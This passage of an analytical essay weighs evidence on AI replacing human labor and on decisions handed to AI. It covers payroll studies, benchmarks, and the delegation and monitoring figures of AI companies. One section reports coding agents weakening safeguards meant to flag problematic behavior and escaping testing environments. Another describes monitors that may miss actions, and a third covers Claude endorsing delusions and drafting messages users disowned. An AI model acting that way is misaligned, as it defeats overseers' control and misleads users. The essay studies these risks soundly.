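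Amodei also announced a waiting period before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland gives estimates for two lengths of waiting period, assuming in both cases that developers continue to wait as AI takes over more of the research.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
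| 14 days, which Anthropic is adopting as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had earlier argued could greatly reduce the danger.

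The difference between the two waiting periods is some evidence of competitive pressure. Acting alone, Anthropic is accepting between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei thinks every company should observe. Anthropic may extend its wait after the experiment, but the gap is what one would expect from a company that thinks a longer wait is right and fears adopting it alone.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also reward caution. It describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract talented staff and rivals copy those practices to avoid losing recruits. Amodei asks candidates who accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that "almost without fail" those companies become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Competition would then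 be spreading practices that support oversight, but the evidence is the recollection of an executive whose company benefits from the story. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition drives a real race to the bottom, and that staying ahead, which gives Anthropic more influence over others, speeds up the whole field.

Investors did not obviously object to the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since Amodei announced several things together and the share price had been volatile the week before, but it counts against the idea that investors immediately punish any restraint.

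Agreements between rivals can reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because everyone who joins takes on the same burden. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, writes that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, and relays reports that Meta's chief executive wrote the text.

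On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for these promises. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. A board committee should also meet by January 31 to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

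The accord shows that fierce competitors can agree to shared checks without a law, at least when the checks cost little and the president asks for them. Its weakness is that each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. An auditor who finds serious problems could lose the client to a more lenient one. Amodei favors legislation requiring testing by government agencies or organizations they license. Licensing alone would not be enough, because Gujarat's auditors had the regulator's approval when they filed the false reports. The trial there suggests that companies also should not choose or pay their own auditors.

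## Measurements of AI replacing human labor

Current data bear most directly on the forecast that machines will outcompete people in almost every kind of work. Labor substitution means AI doing work that a person would otherwise have been paid to do. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, so each study needs a comparison group, such as similar workers whose jobs AI affects less or similar firms that have not adopted it. The results depend heavily on the choice of group.

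### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed US figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations, while construction has low exposure.

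Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6 percent.

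Employers hired fewer young workers in exposed jobs but did not dismiss them any faster than others. The decline in their employment was steepest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude models to do whole tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use Claude as a collaborator. Base pay hardly changed, although the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

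### Interest rates, schooling and the pandemic

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, Iscenko and Millet found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022, which is early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) relays reports that the Fed collected from employers. A Boston staffing firm said AI had played no part in layoffs at some larger companies, though an IT services firm had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead.

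Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. With this control, the gap in employment growth between the young workers most and least exposed to AI stayed at 18 percentage points, and it kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall. The test is imperfect because the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries that produce goods.

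Education is a stronger alternative explanation for the gap. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pandemic may have damaged recent graduates' schooling. It is also possible that AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

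The pandemic also distorted the starting point, because jobs exposed to AI did unusually well in 2020, when office staff could work from home. Relative employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs has fallen about 30 points from its peak. The first 13 points only reversed the boom, returning it to its 2018–2019 level around the time ChatGPT appeared. The other 17 points took it below that level.

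ADP's clients don't perfectly represent the country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey whose result was compatible with no gap. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. Their results differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Young people's employment in exposed office jobs has probably fallen behind, but 19 percent is likely too high an estimate for the economy as a whole.

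### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing firms avoids some of these problems. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) use LinkedIn résumés and job postings from about 281,000 US firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. Only 3.7 percent of the firms had done so by March 2025, but these employed about 16 percent of the workers.

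Junior employment followed parallel trends at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. As in the payroll data, the fall came mainly from less hiring. Senior employment kept growing. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no evidence that junior jobs at adopting firms respond more strongly to surprise changes in interest rates.

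The decline began surprisingly early, in early 2023, when few firms could have automated much junior work because ChatGPT had been out for only months. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers may have stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over later, though they cannot test this directly with their data. If they are right, part of the decline reflects what managers expected of AI rather than what it could already do, and hiring could recover if those expectations were too optimistic.

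### No effect on Danish earnings

The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to administrative records to see how earnings and hours changed with adoption. Most employers in exposed occupations had started chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. But two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces.

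An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for intensive users, early adopters and early-career jobs. Employers did add tasks such as overseeing AI output, and some chatbot users moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings.

The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. If employment in those jobs is 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, total employment is lower by at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19, or about 1 percent. A typical workplace could lose that much without exceeding the Danish upper bound of 2 percent. The finding on early-career jobs is harder to reconcile, although we can infer little about young people who weren't hired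 from the earnings of those who have jobs. The two labor markets may also differ.

### Graduates and the unemployed

A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), compares new graduates by college major. Those whose majors were most exposed to AI initially had employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, Smith (2026) likewise concludes that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

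But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included those who wanted a job but were not looking for one, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either. Both results can be true, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop has lost income but is not unemployed, and an average over all majors can hide losses in a few.

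By contrast, Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people in those occupations take longer to find new jobs. But according to Brookings, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less for exposed workers. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attribute roughly half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023 to less-exposed workers, and call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor.

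The Budget Lab at Yale measures how the mix of occupations changes across the whole economy, since large-scale automation should shrink the share of workers in the jobs most at risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the lab's first result, broad stability 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's update of October 14, 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

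A gloomier report, from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 implies, a shortfall of about 4.5 percent, as summarized by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Unlike that fall, the 1.5 million estimate depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

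### Benchmarks of paid work

Employment data lag behind the technology, so developers and researchers also test AI on work that people are paid for. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, uses tasks such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, drawn from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which took a person about seven hours on average. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

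The best model at launch matched or beat the professional in nearly half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in 71 percent of them in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 in 83 percent in March 2026. Ties count in the AI's favor, so an AI exactly as good as the professional would score somewhat above 50 percent. By this standard, AI passed the typical professional on short, well-defined tasks within about six months.

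The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, initially produced very different results. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and game development, that took people an average of 29 hours each. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best system at launch succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The systems tested at launch are now more than a year old, so this result is useful as a baseline for measuring progress but not as an estimate of what AI can do in late 2026.

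The two tests appeared a month apart, so better technology cannot explain the difference between their first results. Remote Labor Index projects are longer than GDPval tasks, often involve several kinds of file, and count as failures if one essential part is missing. Each GDPval task includes the documents the AI needs and requires one piece of work. Many jobs also require finding out what a client wants, noticing when the instructions are wrong, and taking responsibility for the result.

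A high score on either test would therefore not show that employers can do without a person. According to EconoTimes, Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could handle much of the analytical work of the council, which had roughly 35 staff. He considers meetings, testimony and persuasion less exposed to AI. Cheaper work can also increase demand. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, said that AI tools built for two federal offices helped increase demand for economists there. Even when a machine is good enough, a person may be cheaper, as Thompson and colleagues argued.

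Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) tries to measure the gap between what language models could do at work and what people use them for. Its measure, "observed exposure", counts the tasks that a language model could speed up and that people already use Claude for at work, giving more weight to automated use. The paper finds no significant rise in unemployment among exposed workers since late 2022, but it does find tentative signs that employers are hiring fewer young workers.

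Low benchmark scores do not guarantee that jobs are safe. An AI system that scores zero on the Remote Labor Index, because it can't complete any whole project, might still help a designer finish one in half the time. If clients ordered no more work than before, they would then need half as many designers.

### The labor share

The labor share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, should eventually show whether income is moving from workers to the owners of machines. Kulveit and colleagues write that it has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, which is only roughly right. In 2011, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the labor share in nonfarm businesses averaged about 64 percent from 1947 to 2000. The bureau reported 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

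A fall of ten points is hard to call stability, but other measures look steadier. The Penn World Table, a database for comparing countries, puts labor's share of income across the whole US economy at close to 60 percent in 2019, only a few points lower than in 1950. No official US series covers a full century, since even the annual national accounts start in 1929. The claim of stability is a reasonable summary of the twentieth century, but it leaves out most of what has happened since.

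Economists also dispute how much of the decline in labor's share of income is real. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop, and statisticians have to estimate the split. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in 2013 that about a third of the decline in the official figure came from how statisticians did this. Some owners of private companies also take their pay as profit to lower their tax. Dongya Koh and colleagues argued in 2020 that the long decline disappears if statisticians go back to treating spending on software and research as a running cost instead of an investment.

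Most of the decline, whatever its exact size, came before generative AI. The bureau's measure had already fallen to about 58 percent by 2010. AI's effect so far would also be very hard to detect in this measure. If the missing young workers amounted to 1 percent of all jobs, earned average pay, and found no other work, and if employers kept all the savings as profit, the labor share would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. The bureau's first estimates showed a larger drop, 0.8 points, between the second and third quarters of 2025 alone.

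### What the measurements could detect

The measures respond to different stages of replacement, and the ones that respond soonest are the least conclusive.

| Measure | What it could detect | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI becoming able to do set tasks | Within weeks of a model's release |
| Junior hiring | Employers wanting fewer beginners, or expecting to | Months |
| Unemployment surveys | Large job losses in broad groups; samples are too small for narrow ones | Months |
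| Earnings and hours | A fall in what existing workers' labor is worth | Probably years, because pay adjusts slowly |
| Labor share | A national shift of income from workers to owners | Years, and other causes can hide or mimic it |

The aggregate figures roughly match what a reassuring hypothesis predicts, but many alarming hypotheses predict the same figures for now. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, offers a reassuring one. He expects a long series of disruptions, some of them rapid, mostly within jobs and over years or decades, without persistent mass unemployment. The alarming hypotheses include Korinek and Suh's example, in which wages climb for a long time before they collapse.

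Suppose the chance of no large aggregate job loss by 2026 is 95 percent if AI never replaces most workers and 90 percent if it does so in the late 2030s. The likelihood ratio for late replacement is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Someone who started with a 5 percent probability of late replacement would lower it to about 4.7 percent. With these numbers, the absence of mass unemployment by 2026 is almost no evidence against replacement in the late 2030s.

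The measurements so far are good evidence against faster versions of AI replacing human labor. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* models one outcome in which AI eventually reduces employment by 23 percent, with half of the loss in the first five years. If that process had started when ChatGPT appeared and the early losses had come at a steady rate, employment would have been about 8 percent lower by June 2026. Instead, US employment grew. The measurements are still consistent with the same process starting in 2026.

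The fall in junior hiring is somewhat more informative, because it is steepest where people use AI to automate tasks, which we would not expect if AI had no effect on jobs. But Berger's hypothesis allows for this kind of disruption in particular roles. If the decline spread to experienced workers, that would help distinguish between the two views. In one version of the payroll analysis, workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed jobs already trail their less-exposed peers by 7 points, but in the version that follows firms from 2018, the gap is smaller and could be due to chance. It would be more worrying if experienced workers' pay fell, or if displaced graduates could not find comparable work elsewhere.

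### Junior hiring and horse breeding

The hiring figures resemble the start of the horses' decline, though this is an inference from the two records, not a finding of the employment studies. Breeders cut back several years before the number of working horses began to fall, and American employers have likewise kept their experienced staff and hired fewer beginners. If Hosseini and Lichtinger are right about expectations, the resemblance is even closer, because breeders also had to guess what a grown horse would be worth three years later.

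The economist Claudia Sahm has asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared. Farmers did not face this problem with horses because they stopped needing them. Whether firms face it depends on whether AI can do senior work by the time today's senior workers retire. If it cannot, experienced workers should become scarce and expensive, which would give firms a reason to start training juniors again.

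The parallel with horses is weakest on prices. Breeders cut back because grown horses had become cheap relative to the cost of raising them. Experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI have seen no comparable fall in base pay, although wages adjust more slowly than horse prices. Young people can also take other kinds of work, and employment for their age group grew in less-exposed jobs, whereas young horses had few other uses.

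Horse breeders cut back in the mid-1890s, before tractors mattered, but that cutback was not an early sign of decline. If high interest rates had caused the fall in junior hiring, hiring should have started to recover as rates came down, but by mid-2026 it had not. This suggests a more lasting cause, which could be AI, remote work, or the schooling that today's graduates missed during the pandemic.

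## Measurements of decisions handed to AI

People can keep their jobs and still lose influence if AI systems come to make the decisions that used to be part of those jobs. Employment figures do not show this change, because they count an official who approves whatever a system recommends the same as one who reads every file. Companies and researchers have begun to measure delegation directly, but they use "delegation" to mean several different things.

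### Four meanings of delegation

An imaginary city housing office illustrates what delegation can mean.

| Meaning | In the housing office | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for a task | An officer asks AI to rank applicants, then reads their files | Usage logs and surveys |
| Accepting its output without review | The officer signs the ranking unread | Whether officers catch errors that someone has planted |
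| Giving it authority to act | The system assigns apartments itself | Permissions, and the share of actions nobody approves |
| Losing the ability to take that authority back | The council votes to end the system, but nobody left in the office can do the work | Trials of running the office without AI |

Only the last kind of delegation is disempowerment, because until then the council can recover its influence by changing its procedures. One kind need not lead to the next. For example, a thermostat has authority over the heating, but anyone can turn it off. A ministry might give AI no authority and still be unable to manage without its advice.

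People who have the right to stop an automated system may still be unable to stop it in time. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, began sending millions of unwanted orders. The staff were free to shut it down but did not know what was wrong, and one of their attempted repairs made the problem worse. They took about 45 minutes to stop the trading, which cost the firm more than $460 million.

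### Delegation inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

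These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not of all research, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign. If agents always finished 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, an increase in the share of easy tasks from 26 to 72 percent would raise overall success from 23 to 46 percent with no improvement in the agents. Better agents probably explain much of the real increase, but these figures don't show how much. People may also have checked the results of tasks that agents finished without help.

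The volume of delegated work is better evidence of how closely people could be checking it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day checking could give each hour of agent activity only about ten minutes.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power. This roughly measures how much teams would lose by taking the work back, though people who would give up a lot to keep a tool may still be able to work without it. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra. They also said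 that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for Astra's successor. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of AI in coming up with ideas. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

Anthropic measures the share of its research and development that AI leads, meaning that AI does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and none of it was fully autonomous. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of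 automation. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, so many tasks may have been close to counting as AI-led, and a modest improvement could have moved them into that category at the same time.

Anthropic's figures on oversight are more relevant to disempowerment. In August, a monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which people examine the 50 or so with the highest priority. Software does nearly all of this monitoring, and what people see depends on how it ranks the transcripts. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses actions it should block.

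EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, and that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. In these incidents, agents went beyond the authority people gave them, which is a reason to doubt that written permissions describe what a system can do. OpenAI still decides whether to run the agents, so the incidents are not examples of lasting loss of control.

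Both companies sell the agents they are measuring. A high success rate advertises the product, and a low rate of blocked actions suggests that it is safe. Outside checks have only partly remedied this so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside it, with access similar to its own risk assessors'.

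### How users supervise AI

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, distinguishes automation, in which users hand over a task, from augmentation, in which they work on it with Claude. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77 percent of business use through its API as automation, compared with about 50 percent of use in its chat app. An API lets a company build Claude into its own software, which often runs without a person there to work with Claude.

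Automation has not risen steadily since then. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) studied a week of use in February and found that augmentation had increased slightly in both the app and the API since November. But the number of tasks people hand over can grow even as the percentage falls. If automation fell from 77 to 75 percent of API use while total use doubled, the number of automated tasks would almost double. The Index also records how people give Claude work but not whether they read the results.

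Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring review. It uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on nearly a million actions that agents took through the API. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1 percent of runs grew from under 25 minutes in early October to over 45 minutes in early January, then became somewhat shorter.

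Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours each. METR's figure is only loosely comparable to Anthropic's, because it measures how long the work takes a person rather than how long the agent ran. Still, if people routinely delegate less than the technology allows, measurements of what AI can do will overstate how much authority it has.

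By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turned this off in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who had used the tool 750 times did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

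That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder projects that need more interruptions, and people who never came to trust the tool may have stopped using it. Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A better test would insert known errors and count how many of them people catch, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to luggage scans.

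In the API sample, 73 percent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000 actions (0.8 percent), such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. People had some part in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on highly complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Claude also made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see whether its customers review the work later. Almost half of the actions were in software development, so the averages are weak evidence about fields such as medicine or finance.

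Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff could have intervened less because Claude was making fewer mistakes, but also because they were paying less attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has since become the bottleneck at the company. This suggests that people there still review code, but that they have a growing reason to review less of it, given the competitive pressures described earlier.

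### When workers become supervisors

The best evidence from ordinary workplaces is an April 2026 report by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which studied more than 20 companies across four groups of industries. Where these companies had introduced AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. There was no consistent change in how much skill the jobs required.

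These workers still have a role, but supervisors have influence only if they can recognize a bad decision and know what to do instead. According to EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in an August 2026 paper that repeated requests for approval may make people pay less attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly argued that automating industrial plants leaves operators to handle rare emergencies while taking away the daily practice that would prepare them.

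One of the few measurements of this effect comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at procedures that doctors did without the AI. Doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of these procedures in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomized, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, experienced specialists became noticeably worse at working alone within months. They could presumably regain the skill by practicing, but a new generation of doctors who had always relied on AI would never have developed it.

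### Personal decisions in *Who's in Charge?*

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed study of how people hand personal judgments to AI. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

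One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their position. Taking advice does not by itself count as disempowerment, and losing a skill counts only if it affects how accurately people see the world or how well they act on their values.

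Chat transcripts rarely reveal someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those with negligible relevance, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. For example, it rated the potential for distorted beliefs severe if Claude confirmed a delusion and moderate if Claude endorsed a questionable belief. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates.

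| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments that are not the user's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that do not fit the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severe potential for distorted beliefs. In some real conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them. Users usually asked for this kind of help and seldom pushed back.

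Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and often acted on them, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018 percent, users seemed to have acted in a way that didn't fit their values, and some said things like "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

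The ratings are less reliable than their agreement with human ratings suggests. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation mild would also be within one level, except where the human rating was severe. The study's comparisons between topics are probably more reliable than its exact rates, because rating errors would have to vary greatly by topic to produce the large gaps it found.

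Sharma and colleagues analyzed over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. However, the people who chose to give ratings may have changed. Users may also have complained less about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

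Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. Their ratings were below average when they seemed to have acted against their values, but not when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its models to maximize immediate approval could therefore encourage disempowerment unintentionally. This is a small-scale example of Kulveit and colleagues' fourth claim, that AI may pursue an existing bad incentive more effectively. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, its scores neither favored nor discouraged disempowering answers overall.

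Teams of people and AI could contribute to gradual disempowerment by spreading distorted values through economically important work. The study offers little evidence of this so far. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in around 3 percent on law and government, just over 1 percent on business and finance, and under 1 percent on software. Sharma and colleagues also say that gradual disempowerment could happen without much situational disempowerment, because people might see their position clearly and act on their own values but still have no influence over institutions.

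### Decisions in government

Governments publish much less about delegation than AI companies do, and some of the best measurements come from investigations of older automated systems that went wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency used the MiDAS system to identify fraud between 2013 and 2015. The agency later reviewed the cases and found that 85 percent of the roughly 40,000 accusations MiDAS made by itself were wrong, as were 44 percent of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the figures suggest that human involvement helped but was still far from adequate.

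In Australia, the Robodebt scheme used averaged income data to claim unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people receiving benefits. The government abandoned this method in 2019 during a court challenge and later repaid the money. Both governments had given software real authority over poor people's incomes. Lawyers, journalists and courts forced them to take it back, but this took years and depended on institutions that people still ran.

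Evidence on lawmaking mostly concerns whether AI wrote the text. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters before a member revealed that ChatGPT had written it. *Who's in Charge?* cites a statistical analysis suggesting that British members of parliament use AI to write speeches. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI had helped write about 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024. Legislators who read and understand an AI draft before voting keep full authority over it, but none of this evidence shows how many do.

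The public evidence on military targeting is largely testimony. In 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. If so, people formally approved these strikes but hardly reviewed them. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

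US federal agencies publish lists of how they use AI. The 2024 lists, which leave out the Defense Department, had more than 1,700 entries. They count systems rather than decisions, so a tool that helps decide thousands of benefit claims gets one entry, the same as a tool that summarizes emails.

### The measures that Kulveit and colleagues proposed

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests several ways to track human influence across society. Existing data cover parts of what it asks for.

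| Proposed measure | Closest existing data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
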